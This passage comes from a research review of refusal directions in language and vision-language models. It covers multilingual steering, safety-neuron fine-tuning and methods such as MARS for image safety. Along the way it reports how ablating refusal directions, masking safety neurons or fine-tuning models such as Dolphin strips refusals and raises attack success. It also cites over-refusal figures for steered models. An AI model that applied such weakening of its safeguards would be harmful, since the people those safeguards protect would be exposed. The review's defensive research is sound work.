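Aziz's team built a method that decides whether a prompt is harmful and then steers the model accordingly. It starts by using difference in means to compute one direction for each of ten high-resource languages. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main axes of a set of vectors, turns these directions into ten perpendicular axes. Ten vectors span at most ten dimensions, so this step discards nothing from the original directions. The method then reduces each prompt's activation from thousands of numbers to ten coordinates, one for each axis.

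A logistic classifier combines the coordinates into one number:

g(z) = wᵀz + c

Here z holds the ten coordinates, rescaled to a common range of variation, and w and c are the weights and constant learned in training. The method trains on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from each high-resource language, and the full version adds 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts from the target language. The team then uses the training examples to choose a threshold τ and classifies a prompt as harmful if g is above τ.

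The steering happens at a single layer and uses the direction v̂ pooled from all ten languages. If the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the method adds λv̂ to the activations. Otherwise it ablates v̂. The strength is

λ = Q₇₅(harmful scores) − Q₂₅(harmless scores)

where Q₇₅ and Q₂₅ are the upper and lower quartiles of the scores along v̂ in high-resource languages. If these were 9 and 1, λ would be 8. That is enough to lift a prompt from a low score for a harmless request to a high score for a harmful one. The formula thus supplies the large push that low-resource prompts need, without a separate setting for each language.

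The table shows average refusal rates across the six low-resource languages. Small mismatches come from rounding.

| Model | Examples used | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No steering | 28.8% | 13.5% | 15.3 |
| | High-resource only | 55.0% | 16.4% | 38.6 |
| | Plus 32 + 32 target-language | 62.7% | 20.2% | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | No steering | 70.3% | 10.1% | 60.1 |
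| | High-resource only | 84.3% | 8.7% | 75.6 |
| | Plus 32 + 32 target-language | 90.8% | 11.3% | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No steering | 32.5% | 5.9% | 26.6 |
| | High-resource only | 24.3% | 5.2% | 19.0 |
| | Plus 32 + 32 target-language | 48.0% | 6.5% | 41.5 |

With target-language examples, selectivity averaged 54.5 across the three models, closing about two-fifths of the gap to high-resource languages. For comparison, the team adapted two earlier steering methods to the same data. CAST adds a refusal direction only when a prompt's activations meet a condition, and AdaSteer adjusts the strength of steering to each prompt. With CAST, the models refused an average of 51.9% of harmful prompts and 18.3% of harmless ones, a selectivity of 33.6. With AdaSteer, they refused 59.6% of harmful prompts and 52.8% of harmless ones, a selectivity of only 6.8.

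The models averaged 34.0 without steering, so CAST brought no overall gain in selectivity and AdaSteer reduced it considerably. AdaSteer's low score may be due more to the adaptation than to the method. It averaged about 29 with its original training data, but with the new data it made Llama refuse 88.8% of harmful prompts and 87.5% of harmless ones.

The new method also had some poor results that the averages don't show. On Qwen in Yoruba, it raised refusal of harmful prompts from 43.5% to 87.2%, but the model also refused 48.6% of harmless ones, up from 39.8%. In Amharic, Qwen still refused fewer than a third of harmful prompts. Scores on Global-MMLU barely changed, but they were already close to chance, so they had little room to fall.

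Llama became less safe when the classifier was trained only on examples from high-resource languages. In Khmer, for instance, its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 44.8% to 25.3%. The method ablates the refusal direction whenever the classifier labels a prompt harmless, so a harmful prompt that the classifier misses may lose a refusal Llama would otherwise have given. If harmful prompts score lower in Khmer, a threshold set on high-resource languages would miss many of them. That fits the explanation Aziz and colleagues give for the original failures. The drop in refusals also means that this repair needs to be checked in each new language before it is used there.

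The training examples don't always have to come from the target language. The team trained the classifier on examples from one low-resource language and tested it on the same language or another. They measured performance with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On Gemma, the average was 0.912 when the two languages matched and 0.908 when they differed. It fell from 0.843 to 0.792 on Qwen and from 0.804 to 0.628 on Llama. Low-resource languages therefore seem to differ from high-resource ones in much the same way in Gemma, while Llama needs more language-specific calibration.

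### Prompts that the models still answered

This repair fails on a harmful prompt when the classifier labels it harmless, or when the classifier labels it harmful but the model answers despite the added direction. On Gemma, classifier errors caused 93.7% of the remaining failures, and the model answered after steering in the other 6.3%. On Qwen, the proportions were 32.2% and 67.8%. Llama's failures split almost evenly between the two causes.

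Better calibration could therefore fix most of the remaining failures on Gemma, but not on Qwen. For about a quarter of all harmful prompts in low-resource languages, the classifier flagged the prompt and the method strengthened the refusal signal, but Qwen still answered. A shifted threshold doesn't explain these cases, since strengthening the signal was meant to overcome the shift. The later layers may connect the direction to refusal less reliably in these languages, or the chosen layer may be wrong for some of them, as Ivanova's comparison of layers would suggest. Some of the replies may also be garbled rather than compliant.

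### Borrowing the English direction without target-language data

A simpler method needs no examples from the target language. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) computes a refusal direction from English prompts and clamps it onto the residual stream while the model runs. The paper reports that this recovers refusals in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa, across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its measure of degraded performance on legitimate prompts stayed below 0.08 on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B but reached 1.00 on Llama-3-8B, meaning that the model refused every harmless prompt.

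On Llama, replacing the difference in means with a narrower vector, a single feature from a sparse autoencoder, ended the blanket refusals and reduced the disturbance to the model's output, measured by KL divergence, by a factor of 3.5 to 7. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The original English vector evidently carried more than was needed to make the model refuse harmful requests.

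In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, the method did not improve refusal in Arabic on any model or at any strength. Llama-3 already refused 80 to 90% of harmful Arabic prompts, which left little to gain, but Qwen2.5-7B refused only 11% and still did not improve. The paper attributes this to a geometric mismatch between the English direction and whatever controls refusal in Arabic.

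Other results for Arabic make that explanation doubtful. In Wang's tests, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 84% of harmful Arabic requests, and ablating the English direction removed most of those refusals. The same model refused only 11% in the other study, so the prompts or the scoring must differ a great deal.

### A permanent edit, tested in English and Arabic

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, also carried refusal between English and Arabic, and they had more success. Their method, rank-one safety injection, edits the model's weights so that no steering is necessary afterwards. They computed a direction ŝ from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, then changed every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

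W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength. For an input a, the edit adds α(w̄ᵀa)ŝ to the matrix's output, where w̄ᵀa is the average of the entries in the original output. If that output were (3, 1, 2), the average would be 2, and with α = 0.5 the edit would add one unit of ŝ. The size of the added vector therefore depends on the input, and its direction would reverse if the average were negative. The team reasons that it points towards refusal for a typical input.

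To test transfer, they used another language model to translate their prompts into Arabic and computed a direction in each language. The table shows how often the models refused harmful prompts.

| Model | Test prompts | No edit | English direction | Arabic direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 79.5% | 92.7% | 92.0% |
| | Arabic | 71.8% | 86.7% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 95.8% | 100% | 100% |
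| | Arabic | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Yi-6B | English | 81.3% | 99.5% | 100% |
| | Arabic | 34.6% | 77.8% | 50.9% |

On Llama, the two directions had nearly the same effect. Qwen refused so often before the edit that its results provide little evidence about transfer. Yi-6B is the most informative case because it refused only about a third of harmful Arabic prompts before the edit. The English direction more than doubled that rate, while the Arabic direction raised it by only 16 percentage points. The team suggests that Yi's representation of safety may be less well formed or less consistent across languages.

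Poor measurement of the Arabic direction would explain why the English direction worked better, as it might for Yoruba and Bashkir. But the Arabic direction raised refusal in English to 100%, so it must have contained much of the refusal signal. English may have been an easier test, because Yi already refused most harmful English prompts and needed only a small increase to reach 100%.

Abu Shairah and colleagues measured how often the models refused 512 harmless prompts from Alpaca. After the edit, the refusal rate rose from 0.8% to 4.1% on Llama-3.2-1B, from 0% to 1.0% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.4% to 2.3% on Yi-6B. They give no separate figures for Arabic, so some of Yi's improvement in Arabic could come from refusing Arabic prompts more or less indiscriminately.

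Another of their experiments suggests a way to measure a refusal direction where refusals are rare. The Dolphin models are open models that their developers fine-tuned to ignore safety, so they yield little refusal signal. The team gave them a system prompt telling them to refuse harmful requests, computed the direction, made the edit and then removed the system prompt. On a 3-billion-parameter Dolphin model, this raised refusal of harmful prompts from 50.0% to 86.0%. When they computed the direction without the system prompt, the edit lowered refusal to 33.6%. Similar instructions might produce enough refusals in Bashkir or Tajik to yield a usable direction. Trying them would help show whether those languages lack a transferable direction or Ivanova's prompts failed to reveal it.

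### Training only the shared parts

Steering adds a refusal signal to the model from outside, while fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) can teach the model to produce that signal itself. If languages share the parts of the model that control refusal, training only those parts should make the model safer in many languages at once.

In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts among single rows and columns of the matrices in the attention layers, which they call neurons. They switched off each neuron and measured how much the model's output changed. In every layer, they took the 3% of neurons with the largest effect on 802 harmful prompts and removed those also in the top 3% for 1,000 ordinary prompts. The remaining neurons were the safety neurons for the language being tested, and those that also appeared in the English set were "shared safety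 neurons". The other languages were Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali, all of which the paper classes as "non-high-resource".

They measured attack success, the share of harmful prompts for which GPT-4o judged that the reply fulfilled the request. Masking each language's safety neurons raised attack success on AdvBench prompts from 15.6% to 41.5% in Qwen3-8B and from 30.2% to 67.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. Masking the same number of random neurons hardly changed it. Masking only the shared neurons raised attack success in languages other than English from 18.1% to 27.6% in Qwen and from 34.3% to 40.7% in Llama.

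In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, masking the shared neurons produced between about a sixth and two-fifths of the increase produced by masking the full set, across both models and both benchmarks. They describe the two effects as comparable, but their figures don't support this. Only one of the averages includes English, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The experiment supports partial sharing, with much of each language's refusal depending on neurons outside the shared set.

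Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, instead searched the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They scored neurons by their contribution to refusals and again excluded those that mattered for ordinary prompts. They then looked for two kinds of link between safety neurons in neighbouring layers. The first joined neurons that tended to be active together more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. To find the second, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average on harmless prompts and checked whether neurons in the next layer changed more than they did after random replacements. The links form what the paper calls safety pathways, and pathways that also occur in English count as shared.

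The languages appeared to share much more here. Masking the full pathways on AdvBench prompts raised attack success in Llama from 31.4% to 60.3%, and masking only the shared ones raised it to 52.7%. In Qwen, masking the full pathways raised it from 32.5% to 82.7%, but masking only the shared ones raised it further, to 91.7%, so the effects evidently do not simply add up. The feed-forward layers may share more between languages than the attention layers do, but the two teams' selection methods differ too much to be sure.

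### How much the location of training matters

Both teams then fine-tuned only the English safety neurons or pathways, which make up less than 1% of each model's parameters. The training data paired harmful prompts with refusals in English and several other languages. As a control, they trained random parts of the same size. The table shows attack success on MultiJail, averaged over languages.

| Study and model | Before | Random part trained | Safety part trained | Whole model trained |
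|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Gemma-2-9B | 10.9% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Zhang, Qwen3-8B | 19.9% | 19.5% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Zhang, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5% | 13.1% | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| Miao, Gemma-2-9B | 10.9% | 9.6% | 2.5% | 8.7% |
| Miao, Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 26.9% | 8.3% | 24.5% |
| Miao, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training the safety parts worked best in every row. On Qwen, training a random part achieved almost nothing, which is good evidence that the teams had found parts that matter for refusal. On Llama, training a random part achieved roughly 60 to 85% of the improvement. Much of the benefit there came from the multilingual training data, regardless of which part was trained.

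Neither study shows clearly that the trained models refuse selectively in low-resource languages. The training prompts were all harmful, so a model could do well by learning to refuse more of everything. Zhang and colleagues tested general ability, which held up, but for harmless requests they give only examples, such as a recipe for a "Chocolate Bomb" dessert. Miao and colleagues measured refusal on XSTest, an English benchmark whose safe prompts look dangerous. The refusal rate fell from 0.8% to 0.4% on Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% on Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% on Qwen. The trained models also refused fewer than 1% of questions on a multilingual knowledge test, but this test is lenient because such questions seldom resemble harmful requests.

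Both teams also left one language out of the training data and tested the model on it. In Zhang's experiment on Llama, attack success in Bengali fell from 65.7% to 12.8% on one benchmark and from 72.9% to 15.2% on the other. In Miao's experiment on Gemma, average attack success across five held-out languages fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail. Safety training in some languages therefore helps in others, as expected if the languages share a mechanism.

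### Training in English alone

If the shared mechanism were all that mattered, English examples should be enough. Miao's team derived an approximation that shows why they might not be. Let E be the gradient for English, which gives the direction in which changing the parameters would most increase the model's error on English safety examples, and let T be the gradient for another language. Training moves the parameters against these gradients. When it updates the shared pathways on both languages, the error in the other language changes by about

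ΔL ≈ −η ( TᵀE + α‖T‖² )

where η is the size of the training step and α is the weight on examples from the other language. With English examples alone, α is 0 and everything depends on TᵀE. If E = (2, 0) and T = (1, 1), this is 2, and English training helps. If T = (−1, 1), it is −2, and English training makes the other language worse, even though both languages use exactly the same parameters. Sharing parameters is therefore not sufficient for transfer, because the two languages must also need similar changes to them.

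Training on English examples gave mixed results. In Miao's study, it cut attack success on Gemma from 12.3% to 3.9% on MultiJail, compared with 2.3% for training on multilingual data. In Zhang's study, it raised attack success on the same model from 10.9% to 23.5%. The two teams trained different parts of the model with different settings, which may explain the conflict. On Llama, Zhang's English examples lowered attack success from 31.5% to 11.0%. Miao's result for Qwen is hard to interpret because the paper gives the starting rate on MultiJail as 15.2% in one table and 28.1% in another. The rate after English-only training was 23.4%, which is either worse or slightly better than before.

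Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, studied how refusal carries across languages in ordinary safety training, which doesn't target a particular part of the model. They built RefusEU, a dataset for training and testing refusals in 12 European languages, and used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour one over the other. Training only in English was not enough to make the models safe in the other languages, even for the kinds of harm the English examples covered. Training in several languages could improve safety without lowering scores on Global-MMLU.

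This result is evidence against the hope that developers can align a model only in English and rely on transfer to other languages. It is weaker evidence against a shared refusal direction. English and Polish could still share that direction if English training strengthened the connection to it from English requests but left the connection from Polish requests as weak as before.

### What a repair can prove about sharing

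When an English direction restores refusal in Hausa, the later layers must be able to turn that vector into a Hausa refusal. The vector need not be the one that Hausa requests normally produce, since Joad and colleagues got similar effects by adding quite different refusal directions. A useful control would add the direction for refusing incomplete questions to harmful Hausa prompts. If that direction restored refusal as well as the English safety direction does, the English direction's success would be weak evidence that the two languages represent harm in the same way.

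Aziz and colleagues' classifier is better evidence on that point, because it has to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. With the same target-language examples, axes from high-resource languages outperformed a random direction on all three models. The high-resource axes must therefore carry information that also applies in the target language, so setting a threshold is not the whole explanation. That information could still include the topic differences found throughout PolyRefuse.

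Training also complicates the inference because it can create sharing between languages that did not exist before. Both Zhang's and Miao's teams found more overlap with English after training, so the trained model's behaviour doesn't reliably show how the original model worked. One test of what training changed would be to train a model to refuse in Yoruba, then ablate the refusal direction measured in English before training. If the new refusals disappeared, training would have connected Yoruba requests to a mechanism the model already had, whereas if they survived, it would have built a separate mechanism.

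## Whether text refusal directions work on images

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, argue that a refusal direction computed from text can also strengthen a vision-language model's refusals on pictures, provided that a correction stops it from making the model refuse safe pictures too. This would make refusals easier to strengthen, because harmful text is much easier to collect than harmful pictures with matching requests. That difference is also why vision-language models tend to get little safety training of their own and inherit most of their refusals from the language model inside them.

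### Where the harm is

A request that combines text and an image can be harmful in different ways, and test results for one kind may not apply to the others. The text may ask for something dangerous regardless of the image, or it may be neutral while the image supplies the harmful content, as when a user asks how to make the product in the image and that product is a weapon.

The words and the picture can also be harmless separately and dangerous together, so a model has to infer the danger from the combination. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, call this compositional harm. In their example, someone who is very cold asks for the warmest place to put their hands and attaches a picture of a fire. To isolate such cases, they pair the picture and the question with each other and with benign substitutes, giving four combinations. A model should answer the original question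 when the picture is benign, and should answer a benign question about the fire, but should not tell the user to reach into the flames. Lee and colleagues found that directions that detect compositional harm very well do not necessarily control refusal, much as Zhao and colleagues found for harmful text.

### Applying a text direction to pictures

D'Incà's team computed a refusal direction by difference in means from 100 harmful and 100 harmless text prompts, measured at the last token before the reply. They kept only the harmful prompts that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered. They asked models to caption safe and unsafe pictures from ViSU, a set of 5,000 pairs. The request was always neutral, so any harm was in the picture.

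Their first intervention amplified whatever component an activation already had along the direction:

x′ = x + α r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The component doubles when α = 1 and quadruples when α = 3, while α = −1 gives ordinary ablation. A positive α makes positive components larger, which pushes the model towards refusal, and negative components more negative, which pushes it towards answering. The method therefore works only if unsafe images start with positive components and safe images with negative ones.

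The team first steered with the text refusal direction at α = 1, one layer at a time, on Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), Qwen3-VL (8 billion) and InternVL 3.5 (8 billion). In most layers, the models refused unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, which is evidence that the text direction carries over to images. Refusal of unsafe pictures peaked at layer 31 in Gemma, layer 16 in Qwen3-VL and layer 19 in InternVL. But steering at some layers also caused many refusals of safe pictures; Gemma refused 96.4% of them when steered at layer 10.

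The team then varied the steering strength α up to 3 at the layer where each model best distinguished the two groups. Stronger steering made Qwen3-VL and InternVL refuse more unsafe pictures, but also more safe ones. Gemma refused fewer safe pictures, but by α = 2 the steering was less effective on unsafe ones. High values of α also reduced accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions about images. No single value of α solved the problem, because the direction pushed safe and unsafe pictures the same way.

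### Why the models refused safe pictures

When the team plotted Gemma's activations, safe and unsafe pictures both had large positive components along the refusal direction. The presence of a picture seemed to matter more than what it showed. This fits the results of Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, covers five models and reports that a text-only refusal direction partly overlapped the shift in activations caused by adding an image.

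D'Incà and colleagues took the average cosine similarity between unsafe images and the refusal direction, then subtracted the average for safe images. The difference was close to zero in Gemma and only slightly higher in the other two models.

Safe pictures lean towards refusal even though the unsteered models almost never refuse them. This could be because a component that would indicate refusal in a text prompt is normal for any prompt with a picture. Amplifying it would then take the activation well outside that normal range.

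### Correcting for the picture

The team's remedy, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), begins by estimating a baseline activation for images. The team ran the model on 128 images of random colours and averaged the activations. These images have no subject that could be safe or unsafe, so the average, m, should represent little more than the presence of an image. Subtracting m from an image's activation, x, gives a centred activation, x − m. In Gemma, centring moved the activations for safe pictures towards those for text prompts the model had answered, and the activations for unsafe pictures towards those for prompts it had refused.

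MARS then steers only if the centred activation has a positive component along r̂. It sets the size of the push from the distance between the centred activation and the nearer of two averages from the text prompts, one for refused prompts and one for answered prompts. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the rule amounts to

x′ = x + d r̂ if r̂ᵀ(x − m) > 0, and x′ = x otherwise

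where d is that distance. Suppose that r̂ = (1, 0) and m = (5, 0), and that a safe picture gives (4, 2) and an unsafe one gives (6, 2). Both have positive components along r̂, so the original method would push both towards refusal. After centring they become (−1, 2) and (1, 2), and MARS steers only the unsafe one. If the centred average for refused prompts is (4, 2) and the one for answered prompts is (−4, 2), then d is 3, and the push takes the unsafe picture exactly to the refused average.

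The team describes d as the radius of a trust region within which the activation should stay close to familiar data, but it is doubtful that it would in thousands of dimensions. In the earlier example with 5,000 dimensions, an activation is typically about 71 units from its own group's average, so the push would be about seven times the distance between the two averages. The size of the push also doesn't depend on how positive the component is, so a safe picture that barely crosses zero can get as large a push as a clearly unsafe one.

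The last step, choosing a layer, also uses no harmful pictures. The team scored each layer on a second set of harmful and harmless text prompts. A layer scored well if these prompts gave a refusal direction similar to the original one, if the original averages classified them correctly, and if the harmless prompts fell well on the harmless side. The team chose layer 26 in Gemma, 23 in Qwen3-VL and 25 in InternVL. MARS steers the chosen layer at every prompt token and at the first token of the reply.

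### How well the correction worked

The team added two models for the main tests, Qwen3.5 (9 billion parameters) and Molmo2 (8 billion). The table shows how often each model refused unsafe ViSU pictures, with the rate for safe pictures in parentheses. The last column gives accuracy on MMMU-Pro before and after steering with full MARS.

| Model | No steering | MARS without centring | Full MARS | MMMU-Pro |
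|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2% (0.1%) | 26.4% (4.0%) | 43.3% (1.3%) | 26.5% → 26.6% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2% (0.5%) | 72.8% (63.9%) | 70.4% (10.3%) | 36.5% → 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2% (0.1%) | 97.9% (14.8%) | 78.5% (2.2%) | 39.3% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9% (0.1%) | 66.4% (5.3%) | 51.1% (0.6%) | 35.6% → 24.5% |
| Molmo2 | 0.2% (0.1%) | 97.1% (99.2%) | 68.1% (7.3%) | 34.8% → 34.8% |

Centring helped Molmo2 most. Without it, the model refused nearly every picture, but after centring it refused only 7.3% of safe pictures and still refused about two-thirds of unsafe ones. InternVL improved almost as much. Centring with eight coloured images worked nearly as well as with 128, so it needs very little data.

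The two Qwen models are different because centring did not make them better at telling unsafe pictures from safe ones. With centring, the gap between refusal rates on unsafe and safe pictures fell from 83 points to 76 for Qwen3-VL and from 61 to 51 for Qwen3.5. Both models refused fewer pictures of either kind, which a developer might still prefer if refusing 15% of safe pictures is unacceptable. The text direction seems to separate pictures reasonably well in these models even without centring.

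Qwen3.5 also lost 11 percentage points on MMMU-Pro, nearly a third of its accuracy, and 13 points on the related MMMU test. The paper attributes this to modest over-refusal. But Qwen3.5 refused to caption only 0.6% of the safe ViSU pictures, so a model that rarely refuses to caption ordinary pictures evidently won't always answer harder questions about images.

Choosing layers from text alone also has limits, because the layer that scores best on text is not always the one that best separates unsafe pictures from safe ones. Without its score for how consistent the refusal direction is, MARS picked a different layer in InternVL. With that layer, the model refused 96.3% of unsafe pictures and 21.5% of safe ones, a gap of 75 percentage points, compared with 60 for full MARS.

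ViSU is also an unusual test of safety, because describing an unsafe picture is not necessarily harmful. Steering makes models refuse to describe more of these pictures, but that is different from refusing to help someone do what a picture shows.

### Harmful pictures and videos with neutral words

Other benchmarks test that more directly. HADES originally paired harmful pictures containing written cues with harmful instructions. D'Incà and colleagues also replaced the instructions with a neutral request to explain the activity in the picture. Video-SafetyBench pairs harmful videos with prompts that look benign. The table shows refusal rates on both benchmarks.

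| Model | HADES, harmful words | HADES, neutral words | HADES, neutral words with MARS | Video | Video with MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 85.7% | 17.9% | 59.2% | not tested | not tested |
| InternVL 3.5 | 76.6% | 16.7% | 88.3% | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 94.7% | 62.0% | 98.3% | 28.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.5% | 65.3% | 99.5% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| Molmo2 | 89.4% | 17.2% | 95.8% | 28.8% | 69.2% |

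Changing the words lowered refusal by 31 to 72 percentage points although the pictures stayed the same. Without steering, then, these models depended heavily on the words when deciding whether to refuse. Adding the text direction restored most of the lost refusals, so their later layers can still turn a refusal signal into a refusal when the words are neutral. (The paper gives slightly lower MARS figures for Molmo2 elsewhere, 92.0% on HADES and 67.8% on video.)

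The video results extend the finding to a type of input that was not used to compute the direction or the correction. The effect was limited on InternVL, which still answered 88% of the requests. SASA, a rival method that uses a classifier trained partly on harmful multimodal data, reached 76.9% refusal on the same model, so InternVL's activations probably contain information about harm in videos that the text direction does not capture. On Qwen3-VL, MARS did better than SASA, with 88.2% refusal compared to 40.3%.

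Neither benchmark includes refusal rates for safe pictures or videos with the same kinds of request, so some of the gains could come from indiscriminate refusal. The refusal rates also only measure how many replies contain a phrase from a list of stock refusals. On HADES, InternVL used such a phrase in 88.3% of its replies with MARS, but the safety classifier Llama Guard rated only 79.8% of its replies as safe. So Llama Guard rated at least 8.5% of the replies unsafe even though they contained a refusal phrase.

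All these experiments add the direction, so they show that it can make models refuse pictures, but not that models use it when they refuse pictures without this intervention. *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?* (Han, Choi and Takahashi, 2026) provides some evidence on that question. It found that a text direction affects refusal of mixed inputs in the language model, while directions computed in the vision encoder or connecting module have little effect. But the harm in its main tests was in the words, so the results are weaker evidence about pictures that are themselves harmful.

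### Training on a shift that comes from the picture

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steering to Say No* that images need separate treatment, because steering a model's activations late in the prompt lets the text dominate and the image contributes only weakly to refusal. Their method, CR-VLM, adds a training objective based on how activations change when only the image gives a reason to refuse.

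The researchers wanted to let developers choose which topics a model refuses, rather than to study harmful requests. They tested this with school subjects, treating some as permitted and others as off-limits. For instance, a model might have to answer geography questions and decline questions about other subjects. The pictures and words were harmless, both separately and together.

The team added a stock refusal such as "Sorry," after each off-limits question. They computed a refusal vector by taking the average activation with the added refusal and subtracting the average without it. This produces a signal even in models that seldom refuse. They then trained a small network to shift activations along this vector for off-limits questions and leave them unchanged for permitted ones.

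The objective for vision compares two shifts. The first leaves out the user's question:

v = h(off-limits image, refusal) − h(permitted image)

Here h is the model's activation. The second, u, is the corresponding difference for activations that the small network has adjusted, with the questions included. The network learns to minimise

loss = 1 − cos(Σu, Σv)

where each sum runs over a set of examples. If Σv is (1, 0) and Σu is (1, 1), their cosine is 0.71 and the loss is 0.29. Training turns Σu towards Σv, so that the change produced by pictures and questions together points the same way as the change produced without the questions.

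However, v reflects text as well as images, because the refusal text appears in its first term but not its second. Part of v is the effect of processing "Sorry," which would be there whatever the pictures showed. The same words contribute to u, so u and v could become more alike without the network learning much about images.

In tests on four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, human raters judged that CR-VLM produced refusals for 79.5% to 99.5% of off-limits questions and at most 10.5% of permitted ones. The low rate on permitted questions depended on another training term, which keeps the average shifts for off-limits and permitted questions perpendicular. Without that term, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 80.5% to 100% of permitted questions, depending on the subject. Over-refusal is therefore not limited to directions computed from text.

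The evidence for the vision objective is weaker. LLaVA-1.5-7B's first-token refusal score on pictures with blank text was lower when the team trained the network without the objective. They also compared the network's output for pictures with questions to a reference from pictures alone. Across six subjects, the objective raised the cosine similarity between the two by only 0.014 to 0.059, to at most 0.252. They don't report how much the objective changed refusal rates on ordinary questions with both text and images.

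### Whether the two studies conflict

D'Incà and Yang agree more than their conclusions suggest. The HADES results support the claim that pictures contribute little to refusal by default more directly than any of Yang's own experiments. Yang and colleagues never computed a harm direction from text and tried it on harmful pictures, so their results can't show that such a direction fails.

One model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, appears in both studies. It has weak safety training and refused only 33 of D'Incà's 100 harmful text prompts. A direction computed from those 33 prompts still raised its refusal rate by 28.1 percentage points on unsafe ViSU pictures and by 32.1 on HADES requests, so text directions can work on pictures in at least one of the models Yang and colleagues used. The result also suggests that a few dozen refused prompts can be enough to compute a useful direction, at least in English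 and for this kind of steering, which is relevant to Ivanova's weak Bashkir direction.

Text refusal directions thus seem to transfer to images only partly. A fairer test of whether images need their own refusal direction would compute one from safe and unsafe images, each paired with the same neutral request, and compare it with the text direction at equal strength. If the image direction produced many more refusals of unsafe images without affecting responses to safe ones, it would capture something the text direction misses.

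Compositional harm, where a picture and a question are harmful only in combination, could be a harder case for text directions, and neither study tested it. The text direction would have to separate the picture of a fire paired with the question about cold hands from benign pairings that use the same picture or the same question. Centring on coloured images removes what pictures have in common, but it adds no information about how a particular picture changes the meaning of a question.

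### Refusing because the picture lacks the answer

A model can also decline to answer because a picture doesn't show what the user wants to know, such as what a person in a photograph did the day before. Declining to guess is good behaviour, but it has nothing to do with harm.

In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) sort refusals by whether they cite missing evidence, cite safety, or give no clear reason. They asked InternVL3 (2 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B harmless but unanswerable questions about images. Without special instructions, the models declined between 14% and 35% of the questions, never for safety reasons.

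The team computed a direction from the difference between questions that a model had declined and questions of the same type that it had tried to answer. Adding this direction raised refusal in all 21 combinations of model and instructions, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. In the two conditions where they ran controls, the direction produced 4.9 to 11.9 points more refusal than a random direction or one computed from shuffled labels. None of the models refused any of 704 requests to describe a picture, and accuracy on MMMU changed by less than half a point.

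The additional refusals mostly cited missing evidence, though some gave no reason. Safety refusals replaced answers on at most 1.1% of questions. This suggests that the direction does more than make the model apologise, but the team did not compare it with a direction computed from harmful text. The two directions could still have much the same effect, as Joad and colleagues found for the text directions they compared.

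The distinction also affects how to read the other two studies. D'Incà's list of refusal phrases includes "I cannot" and "I'm unable to", which could begin either a safety refusal or a statement that the picture is unclear. Yang's automatic judge explicitly counts statements such as "I cannot see" as refusals. Sorting D'Incà's refusals by the reason given would help show whether the text direction makes models respond to harm in a picture or only makes them more reluctant to answer.

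## Why images and mixed inputs weaken refusal

A model can refuse a request in text and still answer it when part of the request arrives as a picture. One possible explanation is that the refusal signal from a mixed request points in a different direction than it does for text alone, so the later layers don't respond to it. Another is that the signal points in the same direction but is too weak. A third is that the signal is intact, but the picture, even a harmless one, moves every activation away from refusal.

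The invented numbers below show why these are easy to confuse. They are average positions along the text refusal direction, for a model that refuses anything above 0.6.

| | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Length of the difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Signal turned by 60° | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Signal halved | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everything moved by −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

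Harmful requests end up at 0.5 in all three altered cases, so the model answers them. To tell the cases apart, we need the length of the difference in means and the position of the harmless requests.

### One request in eleven forms

Tests of image safety often use different requests from tests of text safety, so a difference in refusal could come from the content rather than the modality. In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026; not the team that built PolyRefuse) tried to keep the content fixed. They studied omni-modal models, which accept text, images, audio and video. They converted the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench and 500 harmless requests into 11 forms each, producing a dataset of 11,220 prompts called AdvBench-Omni.

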